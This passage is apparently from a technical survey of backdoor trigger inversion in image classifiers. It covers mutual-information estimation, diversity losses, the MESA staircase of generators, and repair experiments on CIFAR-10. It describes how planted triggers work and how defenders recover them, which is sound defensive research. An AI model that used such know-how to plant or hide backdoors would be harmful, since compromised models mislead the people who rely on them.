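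To estimate it, they use a method known as MINE. Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, start from a lower bound that Donsker and Varadhan proved in 1983:

$$I(X;Z) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{p(x,z)}\big[T(x,z)\big] - \log \mathbb{E}_{p(x)p(z)}\big[e^{T(x,z)}\big]$$

$T$ can be almost any function that assigns a number to an output and a noise vector. The first average is over matched pairs, where the output was generated from that noise vector. The second is over mismatched pairs, where the noise vector is unrelated to the output. The inequality holds for any suitable $T$, and the best $T$ makes the two sides equal. Belghazi and colleagues therefore make $T$ a neural network, called the statistics network, and train it to maximize the right-hand side.

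If a generator turns two equally likely noise values into two different triggers, the best $T$ gives matched pairs a score of $\log 2$ and mismatched pairs a very negative score. The first average is $\log 2$. In the second, half of the randomly combined pairs match and contribute $e^{\log 2} = 2$ each, while the others contribute almost nothing. That average is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the bound is $\log 2$, or one bit. If the generator collapses to a single trigger, the output carries no information about the noise, so $T$ cannot distinguish matched pairs from mismatched ones and the bound cannot rise above zero.

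In each training step, the algorithm draws a batch of noise, generates a batch of triggers and evaluates the bound on matched and mismatched pairs. It then updates the statistics network to tighten the bound, and the generator to raise both the bound and the success score. The gradient is biased because the bound includes the logarithm of a small-batch average. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias with a moving average over earlier batches.

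The test used a dataset made by stacking three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. In 26,000 samples, a standard GAN produced 99 combinations, while a GAN with the mutual information term produced all 1,000. PacGAN, a rival method in which the second network judges several samples at once, also produced all 1,000, so the result does not show that an entropy estimate is necessary. The test also relied on knowing all the combinations in advance, and someone searching for triggers has no such list.

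### Where the identity fails

Qiao and colleagues set the conditional entropy to zero because their generator is deterministic. That is correct for discrete outputs, but their generator produces continuous pixel values. *GANs with Variational Entropy Regularizers* (2020) does the same for image generators.

For continuous quantities, the usual measure is differential entropy, which can be negative. A value spread evenly over an interval of width $w$ has a differential entropy of $\log w$. Once the noise is known, a deterministic generator's output is a single point, so the width is zero and the conditional entropy is minus infinity. *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018) explains that the mutual information is then infinite whenever the output entropy is finite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) proves a similar result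 for the input and output of deep networks.

Mutual information between noise and output can't show which of two generators is more varied if it is infinite for both. For example, a generator might multiply a noise value, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, by a factor $a$. With $a = 1$ the outputs cover the whole interval, and with $a = 0.1$ they cover a tenth of it. The mutual information is infinite in both cases because the exact output reveals the exact noise value.

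Adding a little noise to the output solves this. If $\xi$ is independent noise with a fixed distribution, then

$$I(X+\xi;\,Z) = h(X+\xi) - h(\xi)$$

where $h$ is differential entropy. The last term no longer depends on the generator, so raising the mutual information now raises the entropy of the noisy output. With noise spread evenly over a width of 0.01, the two generators score about 6.7 bits and 3.4 bits, in the right order. Rounding the outputs to a fixed number of levels also works in principle, because it makes them discrete, but rounding blocks the gradients that train the generator.

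The generator in the original MINE experiments differs slightly from the one used for triggers. Belghazi and colleagues split its input into a code and extra noise, and measured the mutual information between the output and the code alone. The output can still vary when the code is fixed, so its conditional entropy given the code is not automatically zero. Mutual information is therefore a proxy for entropy, and the generator can increase it either by varying its outputs more or by ignoring the extra noise.

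Qiao and colleagues' generators may still work despite this. The statistics network has limited size and training data, so in practice it returns a finite number, which rises when the network can more easily match each trigger to the noise that produced it. Maximizing this number still helps discourage collapse, but the number is not the entropy of the trigger distribution. *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion about deterministic networks in general, where such estimates often reflect geometry and the choice of estimator rather than information.

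Even with the noise added, large values of mutual information are hard to certify. In *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, McAllester and Stratos (2018) study methods that compute a lower bound from $N$ samples and are right at least 99% of the time for every possible distribution. For $N$ of 50 or more, they prove that this bound will be at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats with a probability of at least 96%. In MINE, the average of $e^T$ is hard to estimate because a few very rare pairs can dominate it, and an event with a probability of $1/N$ has at least a one in four chance of never appearing in $N$ samples.

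The limit matters for real triggers because a three-by-three colour patch has about $10^{65}$ possible patterns, so its entropy can be as high as 216 bits, or about 150 nats. Certifying an entropy that high would take more than $10^{31}$ samples. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the theorem that Belghazi and colleagues used to argue that a moderate number of samples is enough.

McAllester and Stratos's limit applies to guarantees that hold for every distribution, so an estimator can still be accurate on a particular problem. *Neural Estimation of Statistical Divergences* (2021) proves error bounds for MINE under additional conditions. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating two entropies separately and subtracting them, which performed better in their experiments but comes with no guarantee. A rough estimate may be good enough for training a generator, as long as it rises when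 variety does. The limit matters more to anyone who wants to report the estimate as a measure of how many triggers the search has covered.

### Pushing samples apart

Measuring variety by distance doesn't require estimating a probability. Attack generators have used distance since 2017, when two teams trained networks to produce adversarial inputs in a single pass.

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained networks to alter images. Their loss keeps the new image close to the original and pushes the classifier towards a chosen class, while preserving the order of its other classes. The loss has no term for variety and the networks take no random noise, so each network produces only one output per image. The "exceptional diversity of output" they claim came from training many networks. On handwritten digits they trained one for each of the ten target classes,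 and all ten networks succeeded on 283 of 1,000 images. On ImageNet, where they trained 20, one design added nearly the same perturbation in the same place to every image.

*NAG* ("network for adversary generation"; Mopuri, Ojha and colleagues, 2017) was the first paper to add an explicit reward for variety to a generator of universal perturbations. The generator turns ten random numbers into a perturbation that changes no pixel value by more than 10. It resembles the generator in a GAN, but a fixed, already trained classifier replaces the discriminator.

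The fooling loss is

$$L_f = -\log(1 - q'_c)$$

where $c$ is the label that the classifier gave to the clean image and $q'_c$ is the probability it gives to that label after the perturbation. If the classifier is still 90% sure of its original answer, the loss is 2.3. If its confidence falls to 10%, the loss is 0.1.

For the diversity loss, Mopuri and colleagues run each image through the classifier with two different perturbations. They generate a batch of $B$ perturbations and add one to each of $B$ images. They then shuffle the perturbations, so that none stays with its original image, and add them to the same images again. The loss is

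$$L_d = -\sum_{n=1}^{B} d\big(F(x_n+\delta_n),\, F(x_n+\delta_{n'})\big)$$

where $\delta_{n'}$ is the perturbation that image $n$ receives after the shuffle and $d$ is the cosine distance, which compares the directions of the two vectors of class probabilities. Shuffling keeps the image the same in each comparison. If the two perturbations were on different images, the classifier's outputs could differ simply because one image showed a dog and the other a boat.

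The total loss is $L_f + \lambda L_d$, where $\lambda$ now weights distance instead of entropy. The perturbations fooled seven ImageNet classifiers on 77.6% to 96.4% of images, averaged over 100 samples from each generator. These rates were higher than those of the single perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on five of the six classifiers with a published figure, so adding variety did not necessarily weaken the attacks.

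Mopuri and colleagues measured variety by counting the labels needed to account for 95% of a classifier's predictions on perturbed images. On the VGG-F network, the count was 257 for their generator and 173 for the earlier method. They also trained three generators against another network, ResNet-50, with different weights.

| Weight on the diversity loss | Fooling rate | Labels covering 95% of predictions |
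|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89.04% | 253 |
| 1 | 86.64% | 315 |
| 10 | 76.26% | 348 |

Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 added 62 labels and lowered the fooling rate by 2.4 percentage points. Raising it again to 10 added only 33 more labels and lowered the fooling rate by another 10.4 points. No run used a weight of zero, so the comparison doesn't show how varied the generator would have been without the diversity loss.

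The label count is also an indirect measure of variety. A generator that only ever produced one perturbation would score well if that perturbation sent images to 300 different labels. The count is also closely related to the training loss, since pushing class probabilities apart leads to more labels.

How varied a set of perturbations seems also depends on where one measures distance. Mopuri and colleagues argue that repeated runs of the earlier method give very similar perturbations, and they show examples that look alike. Yet Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that theirs were nearly at right angles to one another. Both can be true, because a repeating texture shifted by a few pixels may look the same but match the original poorly pixel by pixel. Mopuri and colleagues also tried measuring distance at two of the classifier's internal layers. This hardly changed the fooling rates, and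 they chose the class probabilities because the resulting perturbations looked more varied to them.

Measuring the distance between the classifier's outputs would not work for backdoor triggers. Every fully successful trigger makes the classifier give the same target class, so this distance is close to zero however different the triggers are. A diversity loss on those outputs would reward the generator for producing triggers that fail. A search for diverse triggers has to compare the patterns themselves or the classifier's internal response to them.

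In more recent work, *The Power of Many* (2025) trains a perturbation generator against a classifier that is reset to random settings at the start of every epoch, so that the generator cannot adapt to one model. The trained generator then serves as a fixed image transformation in adversarial training. Varying the classifier makes the perturbations more general, but it does not make the generator produce several for the same image. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (2025) reports how often its perturbations fool classifiers on new images and how well they carry over to other models, and one strong perturbation is enough to do well on both measures.

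For ordinary image generation, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *JIVE*, criticise methods that generate a batch together and push the samples apart during generation, because this does not directly maximise the variety of the finished images. The criticism applies less to NAG, which compares the effects of finished perturbations. *JIVE* instead uses the generator's Jacobian, a matrix that describes how small changes at the input affect each part of the output, to nudge generation in the directions that change the final image most. It needs no extra training. In a search for attacks, the same nudge could move a perturbation out of the set that works, so the method would need to check that the attack still succeeds.

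### When the two measures disagree

Suppose the planted pattern and its inverse both work in the nine-pixel example, as they did for the checkerboard trigger that Qiao and colleagues studied. The table compares generators by their entropy and by the average number of pixels that differ between two independent draws.

| Generator's outputs, all equally likely | Entropy (bits) | Average distance (pixels) |
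|---|---|---|
| The planted pattern only | 0 | 0 |
| The planted pattern and one that differs in a single pixel | 1 | 0.5 |
| The planted pattern and its inverse | 1 | 4.5 |
| The 46 patterns within two pixels of the planted one | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| The 92 patterns within two pixels of either | 6.5 | 4.5 |
| All 512 patterns | 9 | 4.5 |

Alternating between the planted pattern and its inverse gives a higher average distance than drawing from 46 different patterns. It reaches the maximum, 4.5 over nine pixels, because two random draws can differ in any given pixel at most half the time. The distance score therefore cannot distinguish a generator with two outputs from one that covers all 92 working patterns, or from one that produces pure noise. A generator that has collapsed to two opposite patterns can fully satisfy a diversity loss based on average distance.

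Entropy distinguishes these cases but ignores how different the outputs are. A pair of patterns gets one bit whether the two differ in a single pixel or in all nine. A generator could reach 5.5 bits while producing only patterns from the cluster around the planted one, and a tester who looked only at the entropy could not tell that a second cluster existed.

A continuous generator also has trouble with separate clusters. When the noise varies smoothly from one value to another, so does the output, so a path between clusters has to pass through the failing patterns in between. Mopuri and colleagues checked ten points between two noise values and found that the perturbations changed gradually while the fooling rate stayed high. This suggests that their generator had learned one connected region of strong perturbations, but the test could not show whether it had missed others.

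The output noise that makes mutual information finite also makes it sensitive to distance. Suppose each pixel of the finished pattern has a 10% chance of flipping before the statistics network receives it. For the two patterns that differ in one pixel, the mutual information falls from 1 bit to 0.53, because a single flip can turn one into the other. For the planted pattern and its inverse, it stays above 0.99. Two patterns can never score more than one bit, however far apart they are, so the generator has to produce more patterns to score higher.

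## Mixtures of generators trained at rising success thresholds

An entropy term makes a generator spread its outputs, but someone still has to choose how well a trigger must work to count as a success. Qiao and colleagues use several success thresholds, training one generator for each and mixing the outputs. They call this method the max-entropy staircase approximator (MESA).

### Building a distribution out of steps

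MESA has no examples of valid triggers to learn from, so it relies on the success score $S(t)$ of each trigger it generates. Qiao and colleagues reject Markov chain methods, which explore a space through many small random moves, because a trigger has too many pixel values.

In its ideal form, MESA has five steps:

1. Choose $N$ evenly spaced thresholds, $\beta_i = i/N$.
2. For each threshold, define the working set $W_i$ as all triggers that score above $\beta_i$. If there are none, skip that threshold.
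3. Train a generator $G_i$, called a sub-model, to have the highest possible entropy while producing only members of $W_i$.
4. Give each sub-model a weight $\gamma_i = e^{h_i}$, where $h_i$ is its entropy in nats.
5. To draw a trigger, pick a sub-model at random in proportion to its weight, then take one sample from it.

The choice of weights depends on a lemma: of all the distributions on a set with finite volume $V$, the even one has the highest entropy, which is $\log V$. To prove it, compare any density $p$ on the set with the even density $u = 1/V$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures the mismatch between two distributions and is never negative, is

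$$D(p\,\|\,u) = \int p(t)\log\frac{p(t)}{1/V}\,dt = \log V - h(p) \;\ge\; 0$$

It is zero only when $p$ is uniform. An ideal sub-model therefore has a density of $1/V_i$ inside its working set and zero outside, and its weight $e^{h_i}$ is the set's volume $V_i$. If the patterns can be counted, $V_i$ is the number of patterns in the set.

Weight times density is then exactly 1 inside the working set and 0 outside. Adding up the sub-models and dividing by $N$ gives

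$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\gamma_i\,p_i(t) = \frac{\text{number of thresholds that } t \text{ passes}}{N}$$

With ten thresholds, a trigger that scores 0.87 passes eight of them, so the staircase gives it a height of 0.8. With $N$ thresholds, the height differs from the true score by at most one step, or $1/N$, so the error vanishes as thresholds are added. This bound covers only the rounding between steps. It assumes that every sub-model samples perfectly evenly from its whole working set, which training a network does not guarantee.

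Of the nine-pixel patterns, 130 reach a threshold of 0.25, 46 reach 0.5, 10 reach 0.75 and 1 reaches 1. The patterns that reach each threshold form its working set, and the sizes of these sets are used as the weights.

| Success rate | Patterns | Sub-models that can produce each one | Share of draws, weights 130, 46, 10 and 1 | Share of draws, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.1% | 28.2% |
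| 0.75 | 9 | 3 | 14.4% | 29.1% |
| 0.5 | 36 | 2 | 38.5% | 26.5% |
| 0.25 | 84 | 1 | 44.9% | 16.2% |

With the weights from the theorem, individual patterns have probabilities in the ratio 4 to 3 to 2 to 1, exactly proportional to their success rates. Equal weights heavily favour the strongest triggers, making the planted pattern 147 times as likely as one of the weakest working patterns, although its success rate is only four times as high.

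The published algorithm requires a score strictly above the threshold, which matters when a score exactly equals a threshold. In the example, this rule would shrink the sets to 46, 10, 1 and 0 patterns. Every working pattern would get a height 0.25 too low, the largest error the bound allows, and the 84 weakest would drop out of every set. Adding thresholds reduces this error too.

### Weights in theory and in practice

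The staircase so far approximates the success score. To approximate the density $f$ of the valid trigger distribution instead, Qiao and colleagues use their assumption that $S(t) = g(f(t))$ for some increasing function $g$. The step at each threshold then has to be as high as the rise in density between neighbouring success rates, which depends on the slope of $g$:

$$\gamma_i \;\propto\; \frac{e^{h_i}}{g'\big(g^{-1}(\beta_i)\big)}$$

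They also assume that the slope never falls below some positive minimum, since a slope of zero would make a step infinitely high.

If the density is proportional to the square of the success rate, the formula multiplies each weight by its threshold, giving 32.5, 23, 7.5 and 1. The mixture then draws the original pattern 3.9% of the time, while the exact value is 4.9%. The values differ because a slope only approximates the rise over a step, and four steps are too few for the approximation to be good.

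A defender cannot compute these weights without choosing $g$. In practice, Qiao and colleagues picked a few thresholds by hand and either used one sub-model or mixed the sub-models equally. In their repair experiments, the mixture had ten triggers, four from the sub-model at $\beta = 0.9$ and three each from those at 0.8 and 0.5.

This departs from the theorem, but the theorem's weights would probably be a poor choice for a defender. A three-by-three colour trigger has 27 values. If the working set at a low threshold is 1.5 times as wide in every direction as the set at a high one, its volume is $1.5^{27}$, or about 57,000, times as large. A mixture weighted in that proportion would describe the success scores accurately, but it would almost never draw from the stricter sub-model, so almost all its triggers would be weak.

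The weights would also be hard to measure. Because the entropy is in an exponent, overestimating it by one nat multiplies the weight by 2.7, and a five-nat overestimate multiplies it by 148. McAllester and Stratos prove their sampling limit for entropy as well as mutual information, so no general method can certify the entropy of a widely spread sub-model from a practical number of samples. If the estimates for all the sub-models levelled off at the same ceiling, the computed weights would be equal anyway.

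### The loss that trains each sub-model

A network cannot be trained directly on the instruction to maximise entropy inside a set, because the set's boundary is unknown. Qiao and colleagues replace the strict requirement with a penalty:

$$L_i = \max\big(0,\; \beta_i - S(G_i(z))\big) \;-\; \alpha\,\hat I\big(G_i(z);\, z'\big)$$

The first part is a hinge loss, which is zero for any trigger that reaches the threshold and otherwise grows in proportion to the shortfall. In the second part, $\hat I$ is the mutual information estimate used in place of entropy, and $\alpha$ is its weight.

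Training alternates between updating the statistics network and the generator, as in MINE, and tests each batch of triggers on a fresh batch of images. After training, the defender discards any sub-model whose average success rate is below that sub-model's threshold. The small generator has three layers that turn 64 random numbers into 27 pixel values. Because it has more inputs than outputs, its outputs can fill a volume, as the lemma requires. The outputs of most image generators cannot.

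The best distribution under this loss follows from the softmax result for an entropy bonus. The score becomes minus the hinge penalty, and $\alpha$ takes the place of $\lambda$:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(0,\;\beta - S(t))}{\alpha}\right)$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Every trigger at or above the threshold has the same probability. Below it, each additional shortfall of $\alpha$ divides the probability by about 2.7. Kumar, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Entropy Generators for Energy-Based Models*, use the same relation to train a generator against an energy function, which plays the role of the hinge penalty divided by $\alpha$.

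For the nine-pixel patterns with $\beta = 0.75$, the formula gives these values:

| Weight α | Draws that reach the threshold | Average success | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards 0 | 100% | 0.78 | 3.3 |
| 0.05 | 97.6% | 0.77 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 72.8% | 0.68 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 3.7% | 0.13 | 9.0 |
| 10 | 2.1% | 0.09 | 9.0 |

At $\alpha = 10$ the generator does hardly better than random guessing, which would reach the threshold 2.0% of the time. As $\alpha$ shrinks toward zero, the optimal distribution becomes uniform over the ten working patterns. But when $\alpha$ is exactly zero, any distribution over those ten is equally good, including one that repeats a single pattern.

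Sub-models trained at higher thresholds miss them more often. With $\alpha$ fixed at 0.1, 83% of draws reach the threshold for $\beta = 0.5$, 73% for 0.75 and 49% for 1, because near misses outnumber working patterns more heavily at high thresholds. A single value of $\alpha$ therefore doesn't enforce all the thresholds equally well.

The penalty also depends on whether the hinge applies to a trigger's average score or to its score on each image. *Backdoor Defense with Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reuses MESA's search and writes the loss with a separate hinge for each image. Suppose a trigger gives the target class a probability of 1 on half the images and 0.6 on the rest. Its average score is 0.8, so at $\beta = 0.8$ a hinge on the average gives no penalty, while separate hinges give an average penalty of 0.1. Using separate hinges therefore favours triggers that work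 consistently across images.

### Varying α and β on a real backdoor

Qiao and colleagues tested the loss on a CIFAR-10 classifier with a three-by-three trigger. They fixed $\beta$ at 0.8, trained sub-models with the entropy weight $\alpha$ set to 0, 0.1 and 10, and projected the resulting triggers onto a plane. With $\alpha$ at 0, the triggers clustered at a few points. With $\alpha$ at 10, they spread far outside the working set and their average success rate was low. Both failures are consistent with the loss formula. The researchers used 0.1 in the rest of their main experiments.

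They then fixed $\alpha$ at 0.1 and compared thresholds of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. The range of triggers widened as the threshold fell, and each stricter sub-model's range lay mostly inside that of the next. Real working sets are nested by definition, so this nesting is some evidence that the sub-models were learning something close to them. However, the plots omit triggers that nearly coincide with others, so they show the range of a sub-model's triggers but not how evenly it covers that range. The weights in the theorem depend on even coverage.

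According to Qiao and colleagues, any fixed $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 1 works in practice, but this is hard to reconcile with the exact optimum. At $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.8$, a useless trigger is still 45% as likely as a working one, so working triggers would have to make up at least 31% of the trigger space for half the outputs to reach the threshold. At $\alpha = 0.1$, about one trigger in 3,000 would have to work.

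One possible explanation is that the backdoored models respond to a large part of the space. Another is that the estimator underestimates the entropy the generator would gain by spreading out, so the pull away from the working set is weaker than the formula implies. The right $\alpha$ would then depend on the statistics network's size and training, and a value that works in one implementation may fail in another.

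### Why a mixture, and why by strength

Researchers had already combined several networks in generative adversarial networks (GANs), but to make mode collapse less likely. *Multi-Generator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) trains several generators on the same images and pushes them towards different parts of the data. It describes related methods motivated by the idea that one generator may do well on dogs and cats but miss giraffes. *Domain Partitioning Network* (2019) keeps a single generator and gives it several discriminators, with a classifier to stop them from steering it towards the same kind of image. In both cases, a single large enough network could in principle learn the whole distribution from the data.

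In MESA, a single sub-model cannot represent the full distribution even in principle, because the hinge makes it treat all triggers above its threshold alike. Differences in strength among those triggers appear only when several sub-models with different thresholds overlap. The mixture is therefore part of the definition of the distribution, and it would be needed even if no sub-model collapsed.

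MESA divides triggers among its sub-models by strength. GAN ensembles instead divide data by kind, and some attack searches for language models do the same by assigning different behaviours to different attackers. Because MESA's working sets are nested, its sub-models are meant to overlap, and nothing in the loss pushes them apart. If a model responds to both a checkerboard and its inverse, all the sub-models could settle around the same pattern. Adding thresholds would then describe that cluster in more detail without revealing the other.

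The need for a mixture comes from the hinge, and a different loss would remove it. If the penalty for a trigger is $-\log S(t)$ and entropy has a weight of 1, the softmax formula gives

$$p(t) \;\propto\; e^{\log S(t)} = S(t)$$

In theory, a single generator could learn the same distribution as the whole staircase of generators without needing the mixture weights, which are hard to measure.

Some evidence suggests that a single generator can manage this. Kumar and colleagues trained one generator with an entropy term and an energy function on images of stacked handwritten digits. It produced all 10,000 combinations of four digits, while a standard alternative produced 9,538. However, they trained the energy function on real images throughout, whereas a defender has only a fixed classifier and no examples. *Adversarial Learning of a Sampler Based on an Unnormalized Distribution* (2019) trains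 a generator without examples, using only a formula for the relative density, and adds an entropy term to prevent collapse.

Physicists and chemists have the same problem when they know the energy of each state of a system but have no samples. *Leveraging generative models to assist Monte Carlo sampling* (2026) explains that the usual data-free objective, the KL divergence from the generator's distribution to the target, tends to cover only some of the target's clusters. This happens because missing one of two equal clusters entirely adds only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, to the divergence, however far apart the clusters are. In MESA's loss with $\alpha = 0.1$, the difference is 0.07, and no gradient points towards the missing cluster.

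A common remedy is annealing, which starts with a flattened version of the target and gradually sharpens it. MESA's thresholds look similar, since a lower threshold admits a wider set that is more likely to be connected. But Qiao and colleagues train each sub-model separately, so a sub-model with a high threshold cannot start from the results of one with a lower threshold. Training the sub-models in sequence, from the lowest threshold to the highest, would bring the method closer to annealing.

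Single generators have improved since 2019. In *Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces*, He, Blessing and colleagues (2026) say that earlier methods for discrete systems are prone to mode collapse, and they introduce a method that substantially reduces it. Their method handles systems of up to 2,500 sites, the number of pixels in a 50 by 50 patch. However, the standard test systems follow simple, regular rules, and a neural network's response to a trigger may be much harder to learn.

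The hinge loss still tolerates errors in the entropy estimate better than the logarithmic loss does. With the logarithmic loss, these errors distort the whole distribution, because success and entropy have to balance exactly. The hinge is zero everywhere in the working set, so an inaccurate entropy estimate can leave a sub-model unevenly spread over the set, but doesn't by itself make it favour stronger working triggers over slightly weaker ones.

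Neither approach reveals which triggers it has missed. A defender can easily check that a sub-model's triggers work, but this gives no information about triggers the sub-model never produces. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) describes the same problem for samplers in general. The usual quality measures average over the sampler's own outputs, so they look good even if a whole region is missing. The paper argues that detecting missing regions takes fewer resources than repairing the sampler.

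### What the mixture adds for a defender

Qiao and colleagues write that the ensemble "does not necessarily perform better than a single sub-model", since any one sub-model may already cover the original trigger. They use it because several thresholds provide several cross-sections of the trigger distribution, which help to show its shape, and because a mixture gives a dependable defence when the defender does not know which $\beta$ to choose.

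For the nine-pixel patterns, the table gives the chance that ten random draws include the attacker's original pattern. In one column, the original is the strongest pattern, as before. In the other, it is one of the nine patterns with a success rate of 0.75.

| Source of the ten draws | Original has a success rate of 1 | Original has a success rate of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-model at β = 1 | 100% | 0% |
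| Sub-model at β = 0.75 | 65% | 65% |
| Sub-model at β = 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Sub-model at β = 0.25 | 7% | 7% |
| Equal mixture | 96% | 28% |
| Mixture weighted by entropy | 19% | 15% |

In each column, some single sub-model beats both mixtures, but the best threshold depends on how strong the original trigger is relative to the other working triggers, which a defender does not know. The strictest sub-model is perfect in one case and useless in the other. The second case is realistic, because many of the triggers Qiao and colleagues recovered were stronger than the original. An equal mixture has a reasonable chance in both cases. The entropy weights, which reproduce the success scores exactly, do worse than equal weights in both columns.

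The example is harsher than real repair, since retraining on a trigger similar to the original often disables the original too. This may be why Qiao and colleagues found their repairs not very sensitive to the choice of $\beta$. It also makes the mixture less valuable, because a poor threshold does less harm. They warn, however, that an unsuitable threshold can make the recovered distribution too narrow or too sparse to cover the original trigger.

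### Larger triggers

The computation needed to train a MESA generator depends mainly on the sizes of the networks and the number of training steps, because the generator does not list the possible triggers. A reviewer of the paper by Qiao and colleagues feared that the computation might grow in proportion to the number of possible triggers, and pointed to the 51 black and white patterns in the main experiments. Those were only the triggers that the researchers planted, and the generators searched the full space of colour patterns each time.

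The running times in *Isolate Trigger* support this. *Isolate Trigger* tested a modified version of MESA on three kinds of images. MESA repeats its search for every class, so the last column shows the time divided by the number of classes.

| Images | Classes | Values per image | Time per sample | Time per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 784 | 15.9 s | 1.6 s |
| German traffic signs | 43 | 3,072 | 430 s | 10 s |
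| Public figures' faces | 83 | 150,528 | 3,321 s | 40 s |

From digits to faces, the number of values per image grew 192-fold and the time per class grew 25-fold, even though the classifier also became about 300 times larger. The number of possible images grew by a far larger factor. The running time is still a burden, since Neural Cleanse took 250 seconds on the faces.

MESA's low accuracy was a bigger problem than the computation it required. It identified only 38% of the poisoned classes in digit classifiers with a small square trigger and 19% in the equivalent traffic-sign classifiers, compared with 99% and 70% for Neural Cleanse. With stripes across the whole image, it identified 50% and 19%. MESA did badly even with small triggers, so trigger size cannot be the main cause. Qiao and colleagues had found a wide gap between the attacked class and the others on CIFAR-10, but they gave the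 search the trigger's size. The modified version may not have had this information, or its settings may not have suited the new models.

Liu and colleagues varied only the trigger's size, planting triggers of 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 pixels (27, 75 and 147 values in colour), and retrained the models on triggers recovered with MESA. With BadNets-style backdoors on CIFAR-10, the original trigger's success rate after retraining was 9.5%, 9.3% and 10.8%, respectively. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, it rose slightly with size, from 11.3% to 13.6%, but the other two datasets showed no steady rise. The kind of attack mattered far more than trigger size. Against two attacks that optimise the trigger to suit the network, the same retraining left success rates of between 53% and 78% at every size.

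The search may not have caused those high figures. Liu and colleagues' own defence also recovers triggers with MESA but removes them by unlearning, which reverses the training step that taught the model to respond to them. It left the same two attacks with success rates of at most 13.5%, which suggests that the recovered triggers were useful and ordinary retraining failed to exploit them. However, *Isolate Trigger* weakens this evidence by reporting that unlearning can bring a backdoor's success rate below 30% even with random images in place of triggers, if the defender knows the target class.

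These tests address the reviewer's concern about computation better than the question of coverage. None of them measured how much of the working set the generators found, and that becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows and working triggers become a smaller share of the total. The published version of MESA also assumes that the trigger has a fixed shape and a known size. Qiao and colleagues suggest also generating a transparency value for each pixel, so that one generator could produce triggers of any shape up to a maximum size.

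Another approach is to rule out most possible triggers before searching. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, calls the vast number of possible triggers the key challenge for trigger inversion. One method it describes favours triggers made of few connected pieces and runs the search several times, with a diversity loss that pushes each run towards a new trigger. Removing either part made detection worse. Favouring compact shapes makes the search easier but could steer it away from a trigger made of scattered pixels.

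## Recovering many triggers from image classifiers

A defender who recovers many triggers from a backdoored model hopes retraining on them will also disable the attacker's original trigger. Qiao and colleagues used MESA to measure how well this works, and other teams have built searches that return several candidate triggers. But clean models contain strong triggers too, and some backdoors have no fixed trigger to recover.

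### MESA's defence experiment

Qiao and colleagues tested black and white triggers of three by three pixels. They counted patterns as the same if rotating them, flipping them or swapping black and white made them match, which reduced the 512 possible patterns to 51. For each of these, they took a ResNet-18 (a common image classifier) with 95.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and trained it for ten more passes over the data, with the trigger at a random position on 1% of the images. The 51 triggers had an average attack success rate (ASR) of 98.7%.

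The defender in this experiment has the model, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images and the approximate size of the trigger. Qiao and colleagues used 8,000 images to search for triggers and repair the model, and the other 2,000 to measure the result. To find the attacker's target class, they ran MESA on each of the ten classes with a success threshold of 0.8. The generated triggers had an average ASR above 94.3% for the true target class in every model, while the average for all the other classes stayed below 5.8%.

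To repair the classifiers, they put generated triggers on 1% of the images, kept the correct labels and trained for ten more passes. With β = 0.9, the ASR of the original trigger fell to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case. Retraining on the original trigger, which is the ideal repair, gave an average of 2.4%. As a baseline, they optimised the pixels of a single trigger, much as Neural Cleanse does, and retrained on that. This worked about as well as MESA for some original triggers, but varied widely between runs for others. Across all runs, the baseline's final ASR ranged from 2.4% to 51.4%. The retraining did not reduce accuracy on clean images.

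The gap is a little narrower than it looks, for two reasons. The 51.4% is the worst of 510 baseline runs, ten for each trigger, and the paper describes no repeat runs for MESA. The researchers also identified 0.9 as the best threshold by measuring the original trigger, which a real defender cannot do. Even so, the worst result across all three thresholds and the mixture was below 9.1%.

More seriously, the paper does not report the obvious control of pooling several independent inversions. Qiao and colleagues had ten inverted triggers for every model but retrained on each one alone, while their mixture used ten triggers together. Pooling would not have taken much more computation, because each inversion took five passes over the images and each generator took 50. The experiment therefore shows that many triggers are more reliable than one, but not that a defender needs an entropy term or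 a generator to get them.

Pooling might well have worked, since the inverted triggers varied widely between runs. But it could also have failed for some models, because the baseline's cross-entropy loss, unlike MESA's hinge loss, keeps falling as a trigger gets stronger. All ten runs might therefore have ended among the strongest triggers and missed a weaker original trigger.

The results do not seem to depend on the black and white patterns. With ten random-colour triggers on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the average ASR after repair was about 2%.

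These results depend on knowing the trigger's size. MESA and the baseline both searched only three-by-three patches, which cover 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image. If a defender searches patches that are too small, the candidates won't include the original trigger. If the patches are too large, the search may also find strong triggers for ordinary classes, which would probably shrink the gap between 94.3% and 5.8%.

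### DeepInspect and GangSweep

According to *TRIGS* (2023), DeepInspect, also from 2019, needs only the trained model and no clean images. It first reconstructs substitute images from the model. According to *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (2022), it then uses a conditional generative adversarial network to reconstruct triggers, and tests each of them for anomalies. The network is conditional because its generator receives a class label along with random noise, which lets a single network produce triggers for every class. The label makes the triggers differ between classes, but the generator can still repeat one trigger within a class.

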